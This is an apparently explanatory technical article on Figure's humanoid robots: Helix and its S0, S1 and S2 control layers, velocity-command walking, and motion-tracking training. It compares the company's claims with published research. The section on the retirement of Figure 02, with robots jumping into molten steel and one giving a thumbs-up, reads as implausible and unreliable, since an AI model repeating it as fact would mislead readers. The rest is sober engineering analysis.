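In the launch video, two Figure 02 robots put away groceries that neither had handled before, passing items to each other and using a drawer and a refrigerator. Figure says both robots ran the same weights and coordinated through instructions, such as to hand the bag of cookies to the robot on the right. This is a more modest description than the one in New Atlas' *Figure's humanoids start doing tasks they weren't trained for* (2025), which called Helix a "hive-mind" controlling both robots. Figure did not publish a success rate or the number of attempts.

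Figure's broadest claim in the launch post is that in "systematic testing" its robots picked up thousands of individual items from clutter, including glassware, toys, tools and clothing. None of the items had been used in training. In one example, a robot asked for "the desert item" chose a toy cactus and reached for it with the nearer hand.

A count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Picking up two thousand objects in 2,100 attempts would be an excellent result, but if it took 10,000, the robot usually failed. The claim supports the view that Helix could generalise to many new objects, but it doesn't show how often the robot would drop things in a home.

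The first quantitative results came from package sorting, in which the robot had to take parcels from a moving conveyor and turn the shipping label to face the scanner. Figure's first post on this task compared the robot's throughput with that of its human demonstrators, including any time lost to resets. Adding stereo vision raised throughput by 60 percent. A model trained on carefully selected demonstrations had 40 percent higher throughput than one trained on a larger, unselected set. These figures compare speed and don't measure how many labels ended up facing the right way.

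Figure's *Scaling Helix* supplied that number three months later. With 10 hours of demonstrations, the robot turned 88.2 percent of labels correctly and took 6.84 seconds per package. With 60 hours, it reached 94.4 percent and 4.31 seconds. A larger version of the network cut the time to 4.05 seconds, with accuracy "above 92%". The post's opening summary lists 4.05 seconds alongside about 95 percent accuracy, but in the detailed results the fastest version was not the most accurate. At 92 percent accuracy, about 70 of the 890 packages handled each hour would have labels facing the wrong way. Figure did not report how many packages it tested.

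Two household tasks followed. In Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, the robot folds towels from a mixed pile and puts back extra ones it picked up by mistake. In *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, it separates stacked plates and passes glasses from one hand to the other. Neither post includes a success rate. In both, Figure emphasises that it changed only the data and kept the architecture, which is good evidence that the design was flexible. It is less clear whether one set of weights could do all three jobs, because Figure uses "the same model" and "the same architecture" almost interchangeably.

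### How arm work affected the rest of the body

A robot can do all of these jobs while standing in place, but its hands still do not work from a fixed base. Figure points out that moving the head and torso changes what the robot can reach and see, and that the resulting feedback loops have often made robots unstable.

If the robot leans forward 10 degrees to reach an object at the back of a shelf, its head camera moves forward and tilts down with the body, so the object changes position in the image. If the head then turns to keep the hand in view, the image shifts again. A controller that treats each shift as movement of the object will move the hand to follow it, which can make the robot lean again and shift the image again.

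Helix handles this loop inside one network, S1, which computes the commands for the torso, head and hands together and learned from recordings in which all three moved. The loop is a smaller version of the interference between stepping and reaching, with the torso instead of the legs as the moving base. It is easier to handle because the hips stay roughly in place and a poor command usually causes a missed grasp instead of a fall.

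The lean still affects the legs. If half of the robot's mass lies above the hips, centred 30 cm up, a lean of 10 degrees moves the whole robot's centre of mass forward by

0.5 × 0.3 × sin 10° = 0.026 m,

or 2.6 cm, about two thirds of the shift caused by the stack of dishes in the first section. Some other controller had to compensate. The position data that Figure lists for the original S1 covers only wrists and fingers, with no leg joints and no forces under the feet.

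The package work brought a clearer sign of the problem. In the later version, Figure gave S1 a measure of the forces that the robot applied to its surroundings, along with a history of its recent hand, torso and head positions. One benefit, Figure writes, was that the robot controlled these forces better "to avoid losing balance". Pressing on a conveyor unloads the feet. If a 60 kg robot pushes down with 50 newtons half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the pressure point under its feet has to move back by

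50 × 0.5 / (60 × 9.81 − 50) = 0.046 m,

about 4.6 cm towards the heels. The upper-body network could not move the feet in response, but it could learn to press less hard.

Fast arm movements also put more strain on the legs. Figure found it could speed up S1 after training by compressing each chunk of commands, a technique it calls "sport mode". If the robot performs a one-second movement in 0.8 seconds, its speeds rise by 25 percent, while its accelerations and the horizontal forces that the feet must supply rise by 56 percent. Throughput fell when the speed-up exceeded 50 percent. Figure attributes this to imprecise motions and frequent resets and does not mention balance.

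### A walking policy trained in simulation

In March 2025, a month after the Helix launch, Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* presented a separate network for the legs. Figure trained it in simulation with domain randomisation, varied terrain, and trips, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing produced years of simulated experience.

The reward encouraged the robot to imitate recordings of human walking, including heel strikes, toe-offs and arms swinging in time with the legs. It also encouraged the robot to match a requested velocity, use little power and withstand disturbances. On the real robot, a faster motor loop corrected the torques about a thousand times a second to make up for errors in the simulated motors. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning.

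The demonstration supports the claim that the policy transferred from simulation to several real robots, but it includes no measurements of falls, walking speed or how accurately the robots stop at a target. The post does not mention Helix, carried loads or arms busy with a task. Swinging arms look natural on an empty-handed robot, but one carrying a bowl cannot swing them, and Figure does not explain how it resolved this conflict.

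### Navigation learned from human video

Figure's *Project Go-Big*, from September 2025, connected Helix to the legs. The project collects video from cameras that people wear during their day, partly in homes owned by the property company Brookfield. After training on such video, a robot could walk through cluttered rooms in response to instructions such as "Walk to the kitchen table". Figure used no robot demonstrations for this skill. The same network also produced the commands for handling objects. Figure did not publish a success rate or the number of rooms in which it tested the robot.

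The network's walking output was an SE(2) velocity command. SE(2) is the mathematical name for all positions and headings on a flat surface, and the command consists of three numbers:

(forward speed, sideways speed, turning speed).

A person can enter the same three numbers with a gamepad, as in *Source code for isaaclab.devices.gamepad.se2_gamepad*, from the robot simulation toolkit Isaac Lab. A separate controller then has to work out the steps. For example, a command of 0.3 m/s forward, 0 m/s sideways and a turn of 0.5 radians per second takes the robot around a circle with a radius of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 m.

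This simplicity probably made human video usable. A person and a robot have different legs, weights and joints, but the same three numbers describe how either moves across a floor. In principle, engineers can estimate those numbers from the path of the camera, though Figure does not disclose its method. The wearer's knee and ankle angles would be much harder to estimate because the legs are mostly out of view. Figure describes the result as learning "end-to-end" from images and language, but for walking, the network produced only the velocity command.

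### What a velocity command leaves out

Many ways of walking fit the same velocity command. A robot can cover 30 cm in a second with one long step or two short ones, start with either foot, and stop with its feet level or one ahead of the other. The choice hardly matters when the robot is crossing a room, but it matters a lot when the robot is pulling a heavy door, because it may need one foot ahead of the other. *STRIDER* (2026) makes this objection to continuous walking commands in general and adds explicit targets for each foot, so that the robot can approach quickly and then take a precise stance.

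The command also doesn't specify a posture. Three zeros mean that the robot should stay where it is, whether it has to stand upright, crouch at a low shelf or shift its weight back before a long reach. The original Helix could command a torso orientation separately, so it could lean. But as far as Figure's description goes, it could not command the matching movement of hips, knees and ankles, so the leg controller would have to respond to the lean after it had begun.

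Using a leg as a tool is even harder. A sidestep command might bump a drawer shut with the hip, though the leg controller would treat the contact as a disturbance and resist it. No combination of the three numbers can lift one foot onto a pedal. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *OpenHLM* with a pedal bin. Their conventional interface gave the legs a velocity and a body height, one number more than SE(2), and still could not command the foot movement. A policy that set every joint averaged 85 percent progress on the same task over five attempts.

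The joint-level policy also took fewer steps when placing a cola can, averaging 12.0 compared with 42.3 under velocity control. But velocity control did better in a task that involved squatting to move a cup from a shelf, with 93.3 percent progress compared with 80.0. Five attempts per task are too few to rank the two methods, but the results suggest that a velocity command can work well for tasks within its range.

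How the leg controller learns to follow the command causes a further problem. A typical reward for matching a velocity is

reward = exp(−(speed error)² / σ²).

Gu and colleagues include a term of this form with σ = 0.25. A robot that drifts at 0.05 m/s then loses only 4 percent of the reward, but after five seconds it is 25 cm out of place. Speed errors that are barely penalized in training can therefore make the robot miss a handle. Figure has not published the formula for its own policy.

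Gu and colleagues argue that velocity tracking suits long, regular walks better than the frequent starts, stops and small adjustments needed for arm work. At low speeds, their robot could step on the spot, overshoot or ignore small commands. The input to their own leg policy instead specifies which foot to move next, how soon, and where to put it relative to the other foot. In ten trials, this policy reached requested torso positions more accurately than a velocity-tracking policy. Their high-level planner still outputs velocities, which a small program converts into footsteps.

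Jiang and colleagues improved their robot by using a movement command that carried less information than a velocity command. Their VLA chooses only between forward, backward and no movement, makes similar choices for sidesteps and turns, and sets a body height. When they replaced this interface and its leg policy with a conventional velocity-based controller, success on the real tasks fell from 78 to 54 percent. Of the 36 lost successes, 33 were in the second halves of the tasks, which contained most of the walking. The robot carried a bag to a box and squatted in 13 of 25 attempts with their own controller, but in only one with the conventional controller. Much of the trouble with velocity control therefore seems to come from unreliable execution, which a richer command would not fix by itself.

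Figure's factory work suggests that much of such walking consists of small adjustments. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes robots that loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in South Carolina. They had to place parts to within 5 mm in two seconds, which Figure says required "rapid, accurate foot placement". The company estimates that the robots covered more than 1.2 million steps and 200 miles. If these estimates are right, they took about 40 steps per car and averaged 27 cm per step, which is short for an adult-sized robot.

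The BMW post reports over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation. It also gives targets of more than 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but not the rates the robots achieved. Earlier statements about the project warrant some caution. According to Fortune (2025), Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke in February 2025 of a "fleet" already at work, but a BMW spokesperson told the magazine that until some time in March a Figure robot at the plant had operated only outside production hours, for practice.

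### What Figure has disclosed about leg control

Figure never published a full description of the software that kept Figure 02 upright while Helix moved its arms. The table separates the company's statements from the most likely explanation in each case.

| Situation | What Figure states | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Arm work, February 2025 | Helix commanded the upper body only | A separate controller kept the robot balanced |
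| Walking, March 2025 | A learned policy followed requested velocities | Figure used this policy or a successor in later work |
| Navigation, September 2025 | One Helix network output arm commands and SE(2) velocities | The March policy or a similar one turned the velocities into steps |
| Walking with a load | No description of how the legs allowed for it | The leg controller treated the load as a disturbance |

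The third inference is fairly strong, because the March policy learned to follow the type of command that Helix produced in September. The fourth is weaker. The leg controller may have received the planned arm movements or an estimate of the load, as some research systems do. It is also unclear whether Helix sent walking and arm commands at the same time or switched between them, since "one network" would be accurate either way.

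In January 2026, Figure reported that the balance network in Helix 02 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. So control of the body had still relied on a good deal of conventional code, even though Figure had presented a learned walk ten months earlier. Figure does not say what the code did, but it may have handled standing, changes between standing and walking, or the combination of arm and leg commands. In Helix 02, S1 also set the targets for the leg joints, and the velocity command no longer linked the upper body to the legs.

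### The retirement of Figure 02

Figure began withdrawing its Figure 02 robots after it released Figure 03. On 30 September 2026, Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced that most of the Figure 02 robots were gone. The company said that maintaining the old fleet no longer made sense as the new one grew, and that taking the robots apart would have taken enough of its engineers' time to delay the next model, Figure 04. It also wanted to keep competitors from studying the motors and other proprietary parts.

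Figure destroyed the robots by having them jump into molten steel at a steelworks in Imatra, Finland. It trained a new policy for this in simulation, using stunt artists' movements as a reference. Morales (2026), in *AI robot company decommissioned its robots ‘Terminator-style’ in a 75-ton vat*, reported that one robot held up a thumb as it sank. A few Figure 02 robots remain in storage at the company's headquarters, and any attempt to repeat the 2025 tests on the original hardware would need them.

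## System 0: the balance and movement controller in Helix 02

Helix 02 adds System 0 (S0), a neural network for balance and movement, below the two layers of the original Helix. System 1 (S1) now sets a target position for every joint in the body 200 times a second, and S0 turns these targets into motor commands that also keep the robot upright. Unlike the whole-body controllers of the 2015 Atlas robots, S0 learned to do this in simulation.

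### What Figure has disclosed

According to Figure, S0 has 10 million parameters, an eighth as many as the original S1. It takes in the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base, and outputs actuator commands 1,000 times a second, or five for every target from S1. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion fitted to the robot's joints and more than 200,000 parallel environments.

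The network issues 1,000 commands a second, so each calculation has to finish within a millisecond, which limits the network's size. If it uses each of its 10 million parameters once per command, it performs about 10 billion multiplications a second, which a robot's onboard computer can manage. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger controller that NVIDIA built for the Unitree G1. It has 42 million parameters, takes one to two milliseconds per calculation on the robot's own graphics processor, and runs 50 times a second.

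Balance alone probably doesn't require 1,000 commands a second. In the pendulum model of the first section, an error grows by at most 7 percent in the 20 milliseconds between commands at 50 Hz. The higher rate probably helps more with impacts, such as a heel striking the floor, where forces change within a few milliseconds. Figure's March 2025 walking policy left such fast corrections to a separate torque loop, and S0 may now make them itself. Figure does not say whether S0's commands are torques or positions.

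### Fitting human motion to the robot

Figure trained S0 by motion tracking, in which a policy learns to make a simulated robot follow recorded human movements as closely as physics allows. Software first retargets each recording by looking for joint angles that put the robot in the person's posture at each moment, despite their different proportions.

Copying a person's joint angles to a robot causes errors. If a person with 90 cm legs takes a 72 cm step, the same angles give a robot with 80 cm legs a 64 cm step. If the robot's pelvis still moved forward by 72 cm, its planted foot would slide 8 cm. Retargeting software therefore adjusts the path of the body so that the planted foot stays in place and the joints stay within their limits.

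Luo and colleagues started with about 700 hours of recordings and removed movements that their robot couldn't perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting down, which left 611 hours in 317,189 clips. Figure does not say where its 1,000 hours came from or what it removed.

A retargeted recording contains postures but no forces, so the policy has to learn which motor commands produce the movement. It can't always copy the movement exactly. For example, a robot with heavy forearms may tip over in a posture that a person holds easily.

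### Learning to follow the recordings

Most current motion trackers descend from *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018). Its characters existed only in simulation and included a human figure, a dragon and a model of the Atlas robot. With human motion fitted to its body, the Atlas model earned 99 percent of the maximum reward for walking. It earned 48 percent for a spin kick, compared with 75 percent for the human figure.

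Each practice attempt starts at a random moment of the recording, with the simulated body already in the right posture and moving at the right speed. For example, if every attempt at a backflip began from standing, the policy would have to master the take-off before it ever experienced a good landing, and a jump that ends in a crash earns less reward than not jumping. Starting some attempts in mid-air lets the policy learn the landing first.

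At every time step, the policy receives a reward for staying close to the recording. Peng and colleagues used a weighted sum:

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass.

Each term has the form

exp(−k × squared error),

which equals 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. The constant k determines how quickly it falls. For the hands and feet k is 40, with distances in metres and the squared errors of all four added together.

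Suppose one hand is 10 cm from where it should be and everything else matches. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, the term is exp(−40 × 0.01) = 0.67, and the total reward falls from 1 to 0.95. If the hand is 30 cm away, the term is only 0.03. At that distance, moving the hand a centimetre closer hardly changes the reward, so the policy gets little guidance about how to improve. This is another reason for starting attempts inside the recording, where errors are small.

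An attempt ends early when the robot falls. In *DeepMimic*, an attempt ended when a part such as the head or torso touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time. Without this rule, much of the early training data would show bodies struggling on the floor. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also stops an attempt when the height of a hand or foot strays too far from the recording, even if the robot is still standing.

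Rewards of this kind need no term for balance, because a policy that falls loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In Luo and colleagues' system, the tracking terms add up to at most 7 points per step. Training discounts future points by 1 percent per step, so perfect tracking is worth about 7 / 0.01 = 700 points. If one wrist drifts 10 cm from its target for half a second, the loss is only about 9 points. The policy therefore learns to let a hand miss its target when this prevents a fall. This is usually the right choice, though the robot may spill what it is carrying.

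During training, the policy adds small random variations to its commands to find better ones. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation normally leads to, and training makes commands more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated. Luo and colleagues give the critic the exact state of the simulation, including velocities that a real robot can't measure directly. The policy gets only noisy readings of the kind available on the robot. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

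The walking policy in *DeepMimic* used 61 million steps, or about 23 days of continuous movement, to learn a 1.26-second clip. If that movement were split among 200,000 simulated robots running at once, as in Figure's training, each would contribute about ten seconds.

Some parts of a long recording are also much harder than others, so Liao and colleagues divide each recording into one-second pieces and start more training attempts in the pieces where the robot has recently failed. With this change, policies for three long recordings completed them within 10,000 rounds of training, whereas policies trained without it still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balancing passage after 30,000 rounds.

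### From simulation to a real robot

Engineers then have to prepare the policy for hardware that differs from the simulation. Luo and colleagues vary the friction of the floor, move the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 10 cm and push the robot at random. They also shift the requested positions by up to 5 cm so that the policy learns to cope with imperfect targets.

Liao and colleagues randomise only three properties (friction, joint calibration errors and the torso's centre of mass) and add pushes. They argue that too much randomisation makes movements worse, because a policy that must work under very different conditions tends to become too cautious or jittery. So the "extensive" randomisation that Figure reports is not necessarily an advantage, since the ranges would have to match the differences between real robots.

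Both published methods transferred well to the Unitree G1. Liao and colleagues used the same training settings for every movement, and their robot performed two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. Luo and colleagues' real robot completed 123 of 124 varied movements, each tried once. Its upper body was off by an average of 22 mm, almost the same as in simulation, but its feet were off by 54 mm, up from 29 mm.

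These errors are measured relative to the robot's own body, so they don't include any drift across the room. One trial per movement is also too few to reliably estimate how often the robot would fall if it repeated the same movement all day.

Figure has not published S0's reward formula, its rules for ending attempts, a list of the movements tested, or comparable accuracy or success rates. S0 may therefore differ from the published systems in important ways, although Figure's description fits the same general method.

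In the one long test of the robot's walking, a Figure 03 covered 348 miles in 1.2 million steps over nine days on a treadmill, Brett Adcock announced on 19 October 2026 (Le Fil Robotique, *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance*, 2026). That works out at 47 cm per step and an average of 0.7 m/s. The robot was connected to a power cable. The run is good evidence of durability, but a treadmill requires few of the starts, stops and turns that housework involves.

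### Why one reward can cover many movements

A reward for walking at a given speed doesn't train a robot to crouch, so engineers who rely on such rewards have to write others for crouching and reaching, then decide what the robot should do when it does both at once. A tracking reward measures how far the robot is from the requested posture, whatever the movement, and the variety of movements comes from the recordings. Much of the engineers' work therefore shifts from writing formulas to choosing and cleaning data.

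The method also suits the connection to S1, which supplies the target postures on the robot, as human recordings do during training. These targets include crouches and foot positions that a velocity command doesn't specify.

Peng and colleagues warned in 2018 that a single policy trained on a growing number of skills may fail to learn any of them adequately, and suggested training separate policies and combining them afterwards. Luo and colleagues got much further with a single network by using more data and computing. They tested their tracker in simulation on 7,016 clips of movement types absent from its training. A network with 1.2 million parameters followed 98.0 percent of the clips, and one with 42 million followed 99.6 percent, with a fifth as many failures. S0, with 10 million parameters, is well within this range of sizes.

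Luo and colleagues also claim that their general tracker outperforms a specialised walking controller. In simulated tests at speeds of up to 5 m/s, the tracker, guided by a motion planner, stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for the walking controller. But the walking controller's survival rate fell sharply only above about 2 m/s, which is faster than a household robot needs to go. In a separate test at up to 2 m/s, a version of it stayed upright 95 percent of the time. The two methods' speed errors cross at about 2 m/s, so the walking controller apparently followed slow commands more accurately. For kitchen work, the case for motion tracking therefore rests more on the range of movements it allows than on better walking.

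### Where motion tracking can fail

A recording of a person carrying a heavy box shows them leaning back, but it doesn't include the box's weight. Unless engineers add the box to the simulation, the robot practises the lean with empty hands and learns to balance against the wrong forces. When it later picks up a real load, it has to infer the weight from its body's sensors. Luo and colleagues give their policy the last ten sensor readings, covering a fifth of a second, which helps it infer the weight.

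The randomised properties listed for the two published trackers do not include a weight in the hands. Moving the base's centre of mass affects balance similarly but puts no extra strain on the arms. Some other groups train their controllers with forces on the hands, but Figure does not say whether it did so for S0. Its robot carried dishes across a kitchen in January 2026, so S0 can handle light loads, but Figure has not shown how S0's accuracy changes as the weight increases.

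Unusual contacts pose a similar problem. Helix 02 closes a drawer with its hip and lifts a dishwasher door with its foot. If the drawer is missing from a recording, the hip only swings through empty space, so the policy gets no practice at pushing. Some rewards also discourage such contact. Luo and colleagues subtract a small penalty when any part of the robot other than its wrists and ankles experiences a contact force above 1 newton, so pushing a drawer with the hip can lower the robot's score.

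Contact can also disturb the robot's estimate of its own motion. Liao and colleagues report that their robot occasionally failed when getting up from the ground because its estimator did not account for ground contact by parts other than the hands and feet. S0 takes base motion as an input, so similar errors could affect it too. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the movements that still failed included a crawl and sitting cross-legged, which both involve long contact with the floor.

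S1 can also output a target posture in which no body could balance. Human recordings rarely contain such postures, because the people in them usually stayed upright. For example, S1 might specify a long reach with a heavy object without moving the hips back. S0 cannot match that target and keep the robot balanced, so the robot has to shorten the reach, take a step or fall. Liao and colleagues call such a mismatch a "planning-control gap".

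Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this gap can be large. They connected a vision-language-action model (VLA) to their tracker and first had it predict human body poses directly. The robot succeeded in an average of 27 percent of attempts across three tasks, and its movements were jerky. The average rose to 68 percent when the VLA instead predicted compact codes that the tracker had learned from recorded movements. In the hardest task, which involved throwing a can into a pedal bin, the robot succeeded in six of ten attempts with the codes and none with the poses. S1's joint targets are more like the poses than the codes, though they are already in the robot's own joint angles and need no conversion from a human body. Figure's demonstrations show that direct joint targets can work, but without success rates it is unclear how often S1 outputs targets that S0 cannot follow.

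S0 may also need advance notice of a movement. Luo and colleagues' tracker receives ten future postures at intervals of 0.1 seconds, which is enough for the robot to start shifting its weight before a fast reach. Figure lists no targets, current or future, among S0's inputs, although S0 must receive at least the current one from S1. If S0 receives only the current target, S1 has to include the preparatory shift of weight in its own commands.

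### What the replaced code shows

If S0 replaced all 109,504 lines of Figure's old C++, a moderately sized network can do work that previously required a large program. To make the robot crouch lower, an engineer can also now add recordings and retrain the network instead of finding every part of the program written for a higher crouch.

The number of lines doesn't measure how well either controller works. A long program may contain tests, comments and support for old hardware. The count also excludes the software that Figure had to write or adopt for simulation, retargeting and training. The old code was easier to interpret, because an engineer could look up the line that limited the torque at an ankle, whereas no single one of S0's 10 million parameters has such a clear meaning.

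Published trackers still depend on ordinary code when they run on a robot. Liao and colleagues wrote all their deployment software in C++, including an estimator that calculates the body's motion 500 times a second. Luo and colleagues' robot takes three seconds to move to a standing pose before the policy starts. A separate program stops the policy if any joint moves too fast, then lets the joints yield gently. These safeguards matter because policies trained by reinforcement learning often move erratically after a fall or when something blocks them, as Liao and colleagues observe.

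Figure later acknowledged in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that, until the spring of 2026, stairs, ramps and uneven ground still required "hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention". The claim about replacing hand-written code therefore applies most clearly to whole-body control on flat floors. The same post describes new software that lets a robot reduce its performance or recover when a minor fault occurs.

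### Stereo vision, stairs and a ladder

In January 2026, S0 worked without vision and responded to the floor only through the robot's joints and body motion, so it could detect a step only after a foot had hit it. Figure announced a version with vision in the production post, which Machine Herald's *Figure AI Says Its BotQ Factory Now Builds One Humanoid Per Hour* (2026) dates to 29 April.

The new version uses colour images from the head cameras. A stereo model compares the views and builds a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings, which S0 receives along with its usual body readings. The underlying geometry is

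distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift between the images.

Figure has not published the spacing or focal length of its cameras. If they were 6 cm apart and had a focal length of 600 pixels, the edge of a stair 1.5 m away would shift by 24 pixels between the two images. An error of one pixel in measuring this shift would change the calculated distance by about 6 cm, a considerable part of a stair's depth. The policy therefore has to tolerate errors in vision as well as in movement.

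Figure trained the new S0 by reinforcement learning on thousands of randomised terrains in simulation. According to the company, the robot then used the same network to climb real stairs in varying light, without further training. Figure does not report a success rate, the number of staircases or the range of step heights.

The post also does not explain how Figure combined stairs with motion tracking. Under Luo and colleagues' reward, stepping 18 cm higher than in a recording of flat walking would reduce the term for hands, feet and head by almost half. Figure could have used recordings of people on stairs, moved the targets to fit each simulated staircase, or added a separate reward for climbing the steps. The last option would differ from January's description of S0, in which tracking human motion replaced separate rewards.

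Carrying an object up the stairs would be harder still, because the object can hide the steps. If the cameras were 1.6 m above the floor and the far edge of a box were 60 cm in front of them and 50 cm below them, the box would block the view of the floor out to 1.9 m, which includes the next several footholds. S0 would have to use what the cameras captured before the robot came close to the stairs, and Figure does not say whether the network has such a memory.

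TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) describes an August video in which a Figure 03 slowly grips and climbs a short ladder. Adcock called the climb "fully autonomous". TechRepublic connects it to the vision update, but Figure's April post covers only stairs, ramps and uneven terrain. Humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* notes that Figure did not disclose which control software it used.

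Ladders differ from stairs because the hands have to help support the body. If a 60 kg robot on a vertical ladder has its centre of mass 30 cm behind its feet and holds a rung 1.2 m above them, its hands must pull with

60 × 9.81 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 147 newtons,

several times the force needed to open a typical door. Each time one hand lets go, the other has to take the whole pull. If S0 controlled this climb, it can coordinate arms and legs under much larger hand forces than carrying dishes requires. But a single video cannot show how often the robot slips, and Figure has released no results for other ladders or for climbing with a load.

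## Systems 1 and 2: from camera images to targets for every joint

S0 can hold a robot steady in a crouch or in mid-stride, but only the two layers above it have information about objects such as bowls and counters. System 2 (S2) turns images and an instruction into a goal, and System 1 (S1) turns the goal and the latest sensor readings into a target for each joint. S1 now sets targets for the legs as well as the arms, so it can make the robot extend an arm further or take another step.

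### From the instruction to the motors

"Carry the bowls to the counter" is one of Figure's three example instructions for Helix 02. Suppose the robot is standing at an open dishwasher with two bowls in the rack.

S2 condenses the scene and the words into a latent goal, a list of numbers like the one in the original Helix. The numbers have to distinguish the bowls from the cups next to them. They also have to change once the robot is holding the bowls, because it then has to walk instead of grasp to follow the same instruction. S2 doesn't plan footsteps or divide the work between arms and legs.

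Figure describes S2's output as a sequence of such goals but does not explain where the sequence comes from. A person or a program may supply a list of short instructions, or S2 may break down a broad request such as "unload the dishwasher" by itself. A video of the robot would look the same in both cases, though the second requires much more of the model.

S1 combines the latest goal with images from the head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips, and proprioception from the whole body. It outputs a full set of joint targets 200 times a second. When the robot reaches for bowls in a low rack, one set might bend the knees, tip the torso forward and extend both arms.

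The original S1 output a position and orientation for each wrist, so other software must have worked out the shoulder and elbow angles. An arm with seven joints can usually keep the hand in the same place with the elbow either high or low. The new S1 also sets where the elbow goes, which helps when the robot carries bowls past an open cupboard door.

A drawback of joint targets is that errors add up along the chain of joints from the foot to the hand. If the ankle is one degree off, a hand 1.2 m above it moves by about 2 cm (1.2 m × sin 1°). S1 therefore has to keep comparing the hand with the counter in its camera images and adjusting the targets.

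S0 then turns each set of targets into motor commands.

### Where the reach and the step meet

Suppose the robot reaches the counter with the bowls still 20 cm short of it. It can stretch its arms, lean or take a step. If the bowls weigh 2 kg and the robot 60 kg, stretching the arms moves the centre of mass forward by 2 × 20 / 62, or about 0.6 cm, plus a little for the arms themselves. Leaning far enough to bring the shoulders 20 cm forward takes about 24 degrees at the hips. If half of the robot's mass is above the hips, as assumed earlier, this moves the centre of mass forward by about 6 cm, nearly half the distance to the toes. A step doesn't change the robot's posture, but it takes about half a second and the foot may land slightly off target.

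S1 calculates the targets for the hands and feet together, from the same images and the same goal, so it is the first stage at which reaching for something can change how the robot steps. For example, the legs can stop when the arms can cover the remaining distance, and the hips can move back before the arms extend if the bowls are heavy. How well S1 coordinates these movements depends on its training examples, which Figure has not described.

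Reaching also affects the legs through S0. S0's inputs include the arm joints, so S0 can change the forces at the ankles as soon as the arms move, even if S1's targets didn't allow for the shift in weight.

A step affects the reach differently. If a foot lands early and turns the torso, the hand swings to one side even though the arm joints still match their targets. S0 can detect the turn within a millisecond, but only S1's images show where the counter is. S1 therefore has to detect from them that the bowls are now off to one side and send new arm targets.

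If the robot is close to falling, S0 can also change the reach directly by letting the arms deviate from their targets. S1 then receives the new arm positions through proprioception and can plan from there.

### What changed from the original Helix

The table compares the original Helix and Helix 02, each at launch. A version from September 2025, between the two, already accepted instructions such as "Go water the plants", but it controlled the legs only through a velocity command.

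| | Original Helix, February 2025 | Helix 02, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to S1 | Camera image, wrist and finger positions | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, proprioception from the whole body |
| Outputs of S1 | Wrist positions and orientations, finger movements, torso and head orientation | A target for every joint |
| Joints covered | Upper body (35 degrees of freedom) | Whole body, including the legs |
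| What drives the legs | A separate controller | S0, following S1's leg targets |
| Types of instruction | Handling objects, such as "Pick up the ketchup" | Walking and handling together, such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" |
| Size of S1 | 80 million parameters | Not disclosed |
| Speed of S2 | 7 to 9 Hz | Not disclosed |
| Starting point of S2 | Open-weight vision-language model, 7 billion parameters | Pretrained vision-language model, name and size not disclosed |
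| S1's training data | About 500 hours of teleoperation | Amount and source not disclosed |

Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, and its training used data collected where the robot would work, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's September 2026 announcement of Helix 02's successor. Both details came out only with that announcement.

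A network trained in the kitchen where it performs may rely on the height of that counter or the path around that table. Following the instruction "Carry the bowls to the counter" then requires less understanding of the scene than it would in a stranger's house. It is still unclear whether people recorded the training data by teleoperating the robot, by wearing cameras, or both.

How the examples were recorded also matters for balance. If operators controlled the robot while S0 was running, every example would show a movement that S0 could carry out, and S1 would learn to output similar ones. If the examples came from videos of people, Figure would have had to convert the people's movements into joint targets that suit the robot.

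### Why the layers run at different speeds

The pendulum model shows why a slow layer cannot be in charge of balance. The distance between the capture point, where the robot would have to place the pressure under its feet to come to rest, and the actual pressure point grows in proportion to its own size. If nothing corrects it, after t seconds it has grown by a factor of

e^(t / √(h/g)).

For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, √(h/g) is 0.30 seconds, so the distance grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 0.3 seconds. It grows by about 2 percent in the 5 milliseconds between sets of S1 targets, and by about 50 percent in the eighth of a second between outputs of the original S2.

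Suppose a nudge puts the capture point 5 cm ahead of the pressure point, which stays under the middle of a 25 cm foot. The distance between them grows to 5.1 cm after 5 milliseconds and 7.6 cm after an eighth of a second. A large model also needs time to process its images. If S2 controlled balance and its correction arrived a quarter of a second after the nudge, the distance would be 11.4 cm, and the toes are at 12.5 cm. A slightly harder nudge would force the robot to take a step.

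The bowls and the counter hardly change in that time, so S2 can be slow, which allows it to be large. A network with 7 billion parameters at one byte each has to read about 7 gigabytes from memory for each output. At eight outputs a second, that is 56 gigabytes a second. At 200, it would be 1.4 terabytes a second, several times the usual memory bandwidth of low-power robot processors.

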